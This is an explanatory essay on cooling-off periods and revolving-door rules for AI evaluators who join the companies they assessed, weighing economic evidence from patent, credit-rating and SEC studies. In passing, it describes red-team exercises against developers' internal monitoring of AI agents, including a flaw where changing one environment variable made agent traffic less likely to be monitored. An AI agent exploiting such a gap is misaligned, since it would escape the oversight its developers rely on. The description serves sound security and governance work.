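# Cooling-off periods and revolving-door rules for AI evaluators who join the companies they assessed

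## What AI evaluators do and how they move between employers

AI evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company that assess its models or its safety practices. They try to establish what a new model can do, whether it could cause serious harm, and whether the company's precautions would work. The companies that build the models, known as developers, employ people with similar skills to work on similar problems, often for more money. Whether someone who tests a company's model may take a job there a month later depends largely on who employs the tester. A government scientist leaves under civil-service rules, while a researcher at a nonprofit leaves under an employment contract and any policy the nonprofit has chosen to adopt.

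Most of the vocabulary comes from auditing and bank supervision, where this problem arose long ago. A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes others an honest judgment also has a private stake in its result, even if the judgment stays honest. Recusal means stepping aside from the work that the conflict affects. A cooling-off period is a fixed time after someone leaves an examining role during which they may not take a given job, or may take it but not do certain work in it. The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between examining roles and the companies examined.

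### What an evaluation produces

The best-known results are capability findings, which are measurements of what models can do. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gives models a large set of tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. In the latest round, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some of the newer tasks have no answer key. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and considered none of them useful. Those scores are expert opinion, unlike a test of whether a program runs, which a computer can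 check.

A risk judgment depends more on opinion. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the text a model generates while working through a problem), and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report, the developers approved which confidential facts could be published, and METR then wrote the public version.

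METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much room evaluators have for interpretation. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and, according to Newsroom America's summary, found that AI was possibly doubling its pace. But METR acknowledged that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Outside readers cannot redo the reasoning and have to trust the people who saw the evidence, so it matters where those people hope to work next.

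Evaluators also review what developers write about themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of an Anthropic risk report. It draws on five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen of the reviewers' questions. The reviewers had to decide which questions to ask and when an answer was good enough.

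Some evaluations are done by only one or two people. METR's *Updates* include an exercise, published in March 2026, in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. In another, published in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, also a safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same to OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes its outside assessments as open-ended, with each team using its own methods to arrive at a claim. In work of this kind, the results don't show whether an evaluator stopped looking early.

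### Who the evaluators are

Independent organisations do much of the published work. METR is funded by donations and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It takes no money from developers but accepts large amounts of free model usage from them. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for examining how models behave. Commercial firms also evaluate AI companies. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, though it said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

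These organisations often work with the same few companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did twelve of them in partnership with the developer, which was always OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, with no company involvement. So a METR researcher who has spent a few years on model evaluations has probably dealt repeatedly with two of their most likely future employers in the field.

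Governments run their own evaluation institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and sits within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, according to UK AISI's *Careers*. It tests models before release. Its red team, which plays the attacker to find weaknesses, shares its findings with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, according to *Misuse Red Team*, a UK AISI job advertisement from September 2026. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Its leadership has been less stable. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* said that Chris Fall would reportedly become its new director. Although it is a government body, CAISI lacks the time and model access for rigorous testing, as do METR and Apollo, according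 to *Evaluation Awareness* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. These experts hold public authority for one task and may have jobs elsewhere before and after it. The Commission's AI Office already has a contract with METR, a nonprofit, to support its methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. A nonprofit can therefore advise a regulator while its staff work inside a company that the regulator oversees.

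### Evaluators inside the developer

Until recently, most evaluators worked from outside the companies they assessed, through a login and a series of calls. That began to change in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge days later. Evaluators who work this way are called embedded evaluators.

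Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that METR's team had begun work and would publish its results. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

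On November 16, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The assessors get model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data and conversations with the responsible engineers, but only as each evaluation requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the deal falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo's agreement covers a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

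Where embedded evaluators sit matters as much for the revolving door as what they can access. They spend weeks or months alongside the staff who would be on a hiring panel and who see their work every day. This amounts to a long job trial, even if nobody intends one. METR has already disclosed a case of job talks, a term that covers any contact about possible employment, from a first approach to an accepted offer.

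Some of the closeness between evaluators and AI companies predates embedding. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself altogether. That may be too harsh, since METR volunteered the information and takes no fee. But a rule that applies only once somebody signs an offer letter would miss these ties.

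Developers fear that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Neither measure would stop an evaluator from joining the developer they had just assessed. A developer drafting its own contract has good reason to restrict moves to competitors but little reason to restrict moves to itself.

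### Known moves

There seems to be no public count of moves between evaluators and developers. A few are well documented:

- **2022, OpenAI to METR.** Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded the organisation that became METR. METR's *Beth Barnes*, her staff biography, says that at OpenAI she evaluated code models for misalignment before their release. METR has since assessed many OpenAI models.
- **2025, US AI Safety Institute to Anthropic.** Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Her institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so she had led an organisation that assessed her later employer. That does not mean she ran the tests.
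- **2025, OpenAI to METR.** Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI and is now among the technical staff that METR lists. He went from developer to evaluator, so he had not assessed his new employer.
- **2026, Anthropic to METR.** Joe Benton made the same kind of move from Anthropic, in a year when METR repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

None of this is evidence that anyone biased a finding. People who move into evaluation bring knowledge that outsiders lack, and the UK AISI advertises this in a job notice, which says that applicants' colleagues will include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Such moves call for a rule about a person's past ties to the company under assessment. A cooling-off period addresses moves like Kelly's.

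The list has three inward moves and one outward, but that ratio is not evidence of how often each kind happens, because organisations announce the people they hire, while a departure may show up only as a name missing from a staff page. UK AISI's careers page, for example, quotes Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director without giving either man's next post, so it doesn't show whether either joined a developer. Ordinary testers at METR or Apollo have little public profile, so an outward move by one of them could easily go unnoticed.

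An AI company can also acquire an entire evaluation organization. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to press reports that Mowshowitz relays, and Goodfire turned the offer down. If Goodfire had accepted, all its researchers would have become OpenAI employees without applying for jobs there. A rule that covers only individuals who resign would not have applied to them.

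### Pay and scarcity

Salaries make it tempting for evaluators to move to AI companies, though how tempting depends on where they currently work. METR's *Careers* promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", and advertised salaries partly support this. In early 2026, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional people. A copy of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* advertisement from the same period listed $320,000 to $850,000 for work that also consists of finding out what models can do.

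| Employer | Advertised pay, 2026 |
|---|---|
| UK AISI, misuse red team | £65,000–£145,000 |
| METR, research staff | $250,000–$450,000 |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team (Cyber) | $320,000–$850,000 |

The roles differ, so the table does not show what one person would gain by moving. Still, the bottom of METR's pay range is about four-fifths of the bottom of Anthropic's, and the top of METR's range is little more than half of the top of Anthropic's. The gap is widest for senior people, whose judgments presumably count most in an assessment. A developer can also offer shares, which a nonprofit cannot.

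The pay gap is much larger for a British government tester. The best-paid grade at UK AISI earns £145,000, which would reach the bottom of Anthropic's range only if the pound were worth more than $2.20. The institute also makes an employer pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on base salary, which is £74,605 of that total. The contribution comes to about £21,600 a year, which does not close the gap.

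Barnes told Business Insider that METR was limited by the supply of qualified people rather than by money, as the Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR then had a staff of 35 and wanted to be several times larger. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and by then it was offering up to $503,000 for some posts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls third-party assessment "relatively nascent".

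The shortage comes partly from the nature of the work. Apollo Research argues that detecting scheming takes expertise that building models does not, and that it makes sense to pool the few people who have it and spread them across several developers. This is efficient, but it means the same specialists assess all the companies likely to hire them. It also makes recusal difficult. The six people METR sent to Anthropic in October were about a sixth of METR's August headcount. If two of them had to step aside, METR would have to find replacements among roughly thirty colleagues, some of whom run its operations and do no testing.

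## How the prospect of a job can change an assessment

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. People who propose cooling-off periods usually have that harm in mind, but a move can do damage in three other ways. The evaluator may take confidential information to the new job. Former colleagues may find it hard to be strict with a friend who now speaks for the developer. And the developer may have hired the one person who was giving it trouble. Each problem calls for its own rule:

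| Harm | When it happens | Rules aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Softened findings | Before the move | Recusal during job talks; a cooling-off period before joining the assessed developer |
| Confidential knowledge carried away | After the move | Confidentiality terms; a cooling-off period before joining the assessed developer's rivals |
| Influence on former colleagues | After the move | A ban on dealing with the old employer; recusal of close former colleagues |
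| Loss of a critical evaluator | At the move | Limits on whom the developer may recruit, and when |

### Softened findings

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer can be lenient from the start, when choosing which tests to run. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed and who does the testing. Evaluators choose among the remaining tests, and there is no standard list that would make an omission obvious. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An evaluator can therefore skip the test most likely to embarrass the developer and give a respectable technical reason for doing so.

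Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. If a dangerous ability doesn't appear, the model may lack it, or the evaluator may have stopped too soon. Similarly, if attacks on a developer's safeguards fail, the safeguards may be sound, or the tester may have stopped too soon. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR's lone tester found at Anthropic in March. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read as they run) caused the company's systems to misclassify the traffic of its internal AI agents, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester who gave up before finding it would have reported one fewer vulnerability.

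Evaluators who depend on the developer for data also need to be persistent. In their investigation of an incident at OpenAI last summer, METR and Redwood Research asked how the company had put its datasets together and requested a fuller set of transcripts. An evaluator hoping for a job at OpenAI might have accepted the first set without asking for more.

When the evaluator then writes a conclusion, small changes in wording matter a great deal. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and without that point the review would read as an endorsement.

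Developers often see drafts of these assessments before the public does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. That is a good outcome, but sharing drafts also gives an evaluator who wants to please the company an easy way to do so.

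The last step is redaction. Anthropic said that its cuts to METR's November assessment were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also said that some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. An evaluator has to decide which cuts to contest. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, so that a developer cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But someone still has to argue with the developer over the cuts, which is awkward for an evaluator who might later work there.

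### Knowledge that leaves with the evaluator

Evaluators need deep access to test a model properly, and they remember what they see. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as the details of a research strategy, from tacit knowledge, such as how a company's engineers approach a security problem. Company laptops and checks on outgoing files can protect documents but do little to protect tacit knowledge. Embedded evaluators also overhear conversations, and employees may tell them about worries the employees have not raised with management.

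Four developers opened their internal models to METR for its *Frontier Risk Report*, so an evaluator who joins one of them might know something useful about the other three. METR (2026) explained in February that only the researchers directly involved in evaluating an unreleased model know whose it is, and that everyone refers to it by an animal codename. A researcher who resigns therefore leaves with the secrets of a few projects rather than the whole organisation's. However, the measures METR lists deal with leaks and intruders, and none covers evaluators who later join a developer.

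METR shares its own methods, tasks and infrastructure more widely among its staff, so almost any departing researcher could tell a developer how METR's tests work. The developer could then prepare for the next round. METR eventually publishes much of this material, which limits the harm.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before embedded evaluators may join a competitor of the developer they assessed. They add that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators might pose less risk to trade secrets than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a rival directly. They cite the American rule for senior bank examiners as a precedent, but that rule restricts work for the institutions the examiners supervised. It is meant to prevent favours to a future employer, while the proposed cooling-off period would protect the developer's secrets.

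### Influence on former colleagues

After the move, the former evaluator may represent the developer in the next assessment. Their influence would affect how the two organisations negotiate which tests are fair, how to phrase a conclusion, and what to redact. Evaluators can easily refuse a cut requested by a company lawyer they have never met, but refusing is harder when the request comes from the person who trained them and knows which arguments their team finds persuasive.

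The field is small enough for this to come up often. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same names recurring across the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board, was its chief operating officer and had earlier been a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of another organisation, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these connections changed a result. The accountants' rules that Gyges would apply to METR do not require such proof. Under those rules, having lived with or dated the people under audit is generally enough for a conflict.

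### Hiring away a critic

In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a survey about how people used the models showed little about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Few people could write such a critique. If a developer hired them, the evaluator's next team might choose weaker tests or miss a flaw through inexperience, and outsiders would see no difference in its report.

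In this case the evaluators have done nothing wrong. They were rigorous to the end and then accepted a better job. The developer's motives may be good too, since the person who found a gap in its monitoring is an obvious hire to fix it. So rules about honesty and disclosure don't help. A cooling-off period might help by delaying the departure, but so might a promise by the developer not to recruit from a team that is assessing it.

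Bank regulators have a similar problem, though they have more staff to lose than AI evaluators do. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more educated staff at American banking regulators stayed for less time because more of them left for private employers.

### When softening pays

The usual theory of how future jobs affect oversight is called capture. Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe it from the firm's side. If open bribes are too dangerous, a firm can implicitly bribe a regulator by offering a later job that pays more than the regulator could earn elsewhere. The firm gains if lax regulation is worth more to it than the job costs.

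A similar calculation works for the evaluator. Softening a finding pays if

**qV > dL**

where *q* is the increase in the chance of a job offer that comes from softening, *V* is the value of that job over the present one, *d* is the chance that someone detects the softening, and *L* is what the evaluator would then lose. Suppose, purely for illustration, that softening raises the chance of an offer by five percentage points (*q* = 0.05) and the job is worth an extra $2 million. The expected gain is $100,000. If the chance of detection is one in ten and the loss would be $500,000, the expected cost is $50,000. Softening pays, by a margin of two to one.

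The $2 million is plausible for a senior person. It is five years of the difference between the top of METR's advertised pay range and the top of the range for Anthropic's red team, excluding shares. At the bottom of the two ranges, the difference is $70,000 a year, or $350,000 over five years. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected gain drops to $17,500 and softening no longer pays. On these figures, the people tempted are mainly senior evaluators, who also have the most say over conclusions.

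In the senior example, the two sides balance if *q* falls to 0.025 or *d* rises to 0.2. Nobody has measured either quantity for AI evaluators, and an evaluator could hardly tell a 2% effect on their prospects from a 5% one. The formula is more useful for identifying which quantity a rule changes. Better pay at evaluation organisations lowers *V*, and publishing more of the evidence raises *d*.

*L* is harder to estimate. An evaluator's reputation rests "almost entirely on the quality and integrity" of their assessments, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which suggests a large loss. But if the softening is discovered after the evaluator has left, much of the damage falls on their former organisation.

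*q* can be above zero even if nobody at the developer has made a promise. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain that regulators can see whom the firm has hired before and draw their own conclusions. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that hiring through the revolving door publicly signals the firm's commitment to rewarding lenient regulators. A single well-known hire could therefore raise *q* for everyone who stays behind, at least if they believe leniency was the reason for the hire.

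### When rigour pays instead

Some economists expect the prospect of an industry job to make regulators better at their work. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argues that regulators who want such a job have to learn the industry, and what they learn also helps them regulate it. They may also be more aggressive, to show the firm how much they know. Che adds that even the possibility of corruption can help. A regulator who hopes to strike a secret deal must first investigate to find something to trade, and since such deals sometimes fall through, some of the extra monitoring serves the public.

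*q* then becomes negative, because softening a finding makes the evaluator look less able. With *q* = −0.05 and the other illustrative numbers as before, softening costs the evaluator $100,000 in lost prospects on top of the $50,000 expected penalty, so even an entirely selfish evaluator would be rigorous. This is plausible for much AI testing, since developers hire red teamers to do similar work. Finding the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring probably helped the job prospects of METR's tester more than a clean report would have.

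*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) defends the revolving door on other grounds. It models utility regulation as a game played over many periods, in which each side's choices depend on what happened earlier. If managers and regulators serve terms that start and end together, the firm has very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and the chance of a later job can improve the firm's performance, because good and bad conduct then have consequences beyond the current term. The closest parallel in AI would be a developer that opens up its systems because it expects fair treatment from the same evaluators for years. Such trust is useful, but Salant's result concerns the firm's performance and doesn't show that anyone inspects the firm more strictly.

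### Expertise in complicated rules

Another theory, which Lucca and colleagues call "regulatory schooling", predicts that officials will favour complex rules, rather than lenient ones, because expertise in those rules raises what they can earn in industry. They found that flows of staff in American banking fitted this theory better than capture, although they called their own evidence somewhat naive. In a later paper, Brezis reaches a related conclusion, that the revolving door leads to too much "bureaucratic capital", roughly the value of knowing how the bureaucracy works.

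AI evaluators have an unusual opportunity to make their own expertise more valuable to companies, because many of them are designing the methods that laws may later require. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as Kalkar and colleagues report. People who wrote an elaborate audit procedure would be valuable to any company that had to pass it. They would therefore have a reason to favour tests and paperwork that only specialists can follow, whatever the results. A cooling-off period would do little to prevent this, and outside review of the standards would probably do more.

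### Which theory fits AI evaluation

Several features of the field favour capture. There are few frontier developers, so an evaluator who falls out with one loses a sizeable part of the job market. (Competition partly offsets this, since a company may be glad to hire someone who was hard on its rival.) Outsiders might punish leniency, but they can seldom check the findings, which keeps *d* low. The developer might reward leniency and can recognise it much more easily, because it sees the full evidence and knows which redactions the evaluator fought.

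Evaluators also depend on developers for future access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This dependence gives an evaluation organisation a reason to soften its findings even if none of its staff would ever work for a developer, so a cooling-off period would not remove it. The prospect of a job and the need for access can also influence the same person. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who is offered a job at four times his salary in the middle of an assessment. He fears he will lose both the job and the next invitation unless his report is glowing.

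METR's record is some evidence that criticising a developer need not end an evaluator's relationship with it. METR openly criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and in October Anthropic gave it much deeper access. But Amodei had publicly named METR when he pledged to admit evaluators, so dropping it afterwards would have looked bad. A single case also can't show how developers treat individual critics who apply for jobs.

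The theories probably describe different parts of the same assessment. Finding a new vulnerability shows skill, and the developer can fix it quietly, so rigour there should help an evaluator's job prospects. A published statement that the company has crossed its own warning threshold only exposes the company to awkward questions. If so, *q* is negative for much of the technical testing and positive for the overall judgment, and the wording and redactions are the first places to look for softened findings. Tests that feed directly into a threshold decision deserve the same suspicion.

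### Bias without intent

The formula describes someone who calculates, but most evaluators who soften a finding probably never do. People tend to question unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning. An evaluator who likes a developer's staff and can imagine working with them might find an ambiguous log, think the innocent explanation reasonable, and not ask for more data. A colleague with no such hopes might have asked, and both could honestly defend their decisions.

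The prospect of a job can influence an AI evaluation at many points. Anthropic's own researchers shared METR's uncertainty about much of the evidence behind the November assessment. When honest experts could reasonably reach either conclusion, even a slight preference for one can decide the result.

Most of the usual deterrents also don't work against unconscious bias. Fear of detection and guilt only restrain people who know they are being biased, and an investigator would find no lie or incriminating message. De Chiara and Schwarz make a similar point about tacit deals between regulators and firms, arguing that ordinary anti-corruption policies are ineffective because there is no evidence of an agreement.

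A team's findings can become more lenient even if no individual evaluator does. Developers choose whom to invite, and they could easily come to prefer evaluators whose judgment they consider sensible. Those evaluators would gain experience and influence, while stricter ones would find other work.

Asking evaluators whether a job prospect has affected them is not much use, because they may not be able to tell. Bak-Coleman points out that one of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job at the time. Nothing published suggests that this changed the findings. Recusal takes the person off the work, so no one has to establish whether they were biased.

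## Evidence that future jobs affect examiners' judgments

Economists can't observe examiners' motives, so they have checked whether patent examiners, credit analysts, auditors, government lawyers and bank supervisors treated the firms they later joined differently. Examiners tend to favour their future employers, though the effect is not always large. But in several fields, those who left for industry were on the whole stricter or more accurate than colleagues who stayed.

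### Leniency towards a future employer

The most detailed evidence comes from the US patent office, where individual examiners decide whether to grant each application, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who decided them and the firms those examiners later joined. Examiners granted about 63% of all applications. The grant rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher when the firm that filed the application later hired the examiner.

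The 8.5-point figure comes from the strictest comparison, which adjusts for each examiner's usual leniency and each firm's usual success rate. The margin of error is wide, putting the gap between about 3 and 14 points. Examiners are unlikely to have produced the gap by choosing easy applications, because the office assigns applications almost at random within narrow technical groups.

Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. These patents seem to have had wider legal scope too. Examination usually adds about 65 words of qualifications to a patent's shortest independent claim (a statement of what the patent covers), but it added roughly 12 to 14 fewer when the applicant was the examiner's future employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that errors in the claims data could affect this last result.

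Examiners' leniency towards firms they later joined depended on the state of the economy, which it shouldn't have if they had simply liked those firms and weren't trying to earn a job. The gap averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Examiners who later left were also more lenient towards firms near their old university, the area where they tended to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

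Some of the leniency went to firms that never hired the examiner. The grant rate was 5 points higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer, again in the strictest comparison. Examiners seem to have tried to stay on good terms with several possible employers. If so, studies that cover only the hiring firm understate the effect.

It is unclear how far these results apply to AI. Patent examiners decide alone, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their supervisors' approval as mostly a rubber stamp, while AI evaluators more often work in teams. But AI evaluators have more money at stake. After two years, a patent examiner typically earns between about $75,000 and $104,000, and a law firm might start someone with a law degree at up to $160,000. The maximum pay advertised by METR and Anthropic differs by $400,000.

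Several agencies often rate the same company's credit, so an analyst's ratings can be compared with those of other agencies. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, made this comparison for analysts who went to work for a company they had rated. Before moving, these analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of the other companies they covered. The effect was modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

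Cornaggia and her co-authors compared the ratings with market measures of the companies' credit quality and found that the inflated ratings were less informative. This suggests that the higher ratings were not simply more accurate ones from analysts who knew their future employers unusually well. Using other agencies' ratings as the benchmark could understate the inflation, because analysts at those agencies may also have hoped to work for the same company and rated it too high.

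Stock analysts at brokerages behave similarly. Lourie (2014), in *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, found that in the year before analysts joined a company they covered, they became more optimistic about it than their peers were. *It's Showtime*, a later paper on analysts' careers, reports that Lourie also found them more pessimistic about the company's competitors. An AI evaluator who assesses several developers could likewise favour a future employer by being unusually hard on the others. A check of only the evaluator's work on the future employer might miss this bias.

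### Examiners who were stricter or more accurate

The prospect of a better job can also improve an examiner's work. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and their 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bonds backed by pools of loans) issued from 2000 to 2009. Investment banks bring this debt to market and often hire the analysts who rate it. Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later adjusted each rating. A separate team makes those adjustments, so the original analyst could not hide a mistake. She compared analysts only with colleagues who rated similar products at the same time.

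An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than comparable colleagues was 5.5 percentage points more likely to move to a prestigious underwriting bank, which is 78% above the average chance. Ability alone could explain both the accuracy and the moves, so Kempf also examined cases where an analyst's chances of a banking job changed for outside reasons, such as a jump in the banks' demand for staff. She estimated that raising the chance of a move by one standard deviation improved accuracy by 38–44%.

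Yet Kempf found signs of favouritism among the same analysts. Being optimistic about one bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire an analyst, although being optimistic in general did not help analysts get jobs at banks. This finding depends on few cases, since only 13% of the analysts, or about 32 people, joined a prestigious bank whose deals they had personally rated. The study also compares Moody's analysts with one another, so it would not show whether all of them were too generous to the banks. This matters because many people blame inflated ratings from those years for the financial crisis.

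The best-known evidence against capture comes from a study of government lawyers. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases over misstated company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured their toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

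SEC lawyers who left for law firms differed little from the rest, except that they obtained higher damages in cases where the SEC collected any. The results were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. When the firm ranked at the 75th percentile for how often it did so, rather than near the middle, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. These firms apparently wanted people who knew how to fight such cases, and tough enforcement was a good way to show that skill.

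But none of the lawyers joined a law firm they had litigated against, so we can learn very little from the study about how someone judges a future employer. The study also examines cases only after the SEC has filed charges. *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), a report from the watchdog group POGO, criticised an early version for this, because leniency could lie in decisions to drop an investigation. deHaan and colleagues acknowledge the gap and tried to get around it by looking at heavily publicised scandals, which the SEC could not easily ignore. They found no sign of leniency there either, which is reassuring, though indirect, evidence. A study of AI evaluations that looked only at published findings would have the same problem, since it would miss the tests that an evaluator chose not to run.

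Studies of banking also tend to contradict the idea that regulators trade leniency for jobs, but they don't track individual decisions. Lucca and colleagues collected the online CVs of about 34,000 current and former bank regulators. They found that more regulators left for the private sector in states and years with more cease-and-desist orders and other severe measures. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer should leave when enforcement is strict. However, the data do not show which banks each person had examined, and statewide totals would hardly change if a few examiners went easy on the banks that later hired them.

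In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. Firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its mean in the quarter after such a hire, which suggests that firms were hiring people who knew how to control risk. They found scant evidence of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before and after a hire. However, they could see only public enforcement, and bank examiners keep their ratings and informal actions confidential. They conclude only that any trading of favours "is not flagrant".

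Newer work has mostly strengthened the case that people who move between government and industry are strict on average. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found stricter enforcement among those who had moved in and out of the private sector. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang have since added that these officials oversee more rules and more complicated ones, and argued that this challenges the capture theory. It may challenge only the broadest version of that theory. An official who oversees many complicated rules will probably issue more enforcement actions than a colleague who oversees a few simple ones, and can still go easy on a particular company. Kempf's results show that the same group of people can have high standards on average and still be biased in specific cases.

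### Effects just before and after the move

In several studies, examiners' judgments changed late in their time in the job. The stock analysts Lourie studied changed their forecasts in their final year. DeHaan and colleagues report that in an early version of the paper by Cornaggia and her co-authors, analysts who joined companies they rated tended to be tough until their last year. ProMarket, an economics publication, reports a similar result from an early version of Kempf's study. Analysts who left Moody's did no worse on their future employers' securities on average, but their accuracy on those securities began to fall in their last year.

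The SEC evidence on timing is weaker. Lawyers in their final year were less likely to charge a chief executive, but nothing else changed. DeHaan and colleagues found no difference between lawyers' final-year cases and their own earlier ones, although only 15 lawyers had cases in both periods. They also point out that people who have already decided to leave may put in less effort. That should affect all of their work, not only work involving a future employer. In the published version of the credit-rating study, only the future employers' ratings rose, which looks like favouritism.

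Some AI evaluations take only weeks, so an evaluator could complete several assessments of a developer in the year before joining it.

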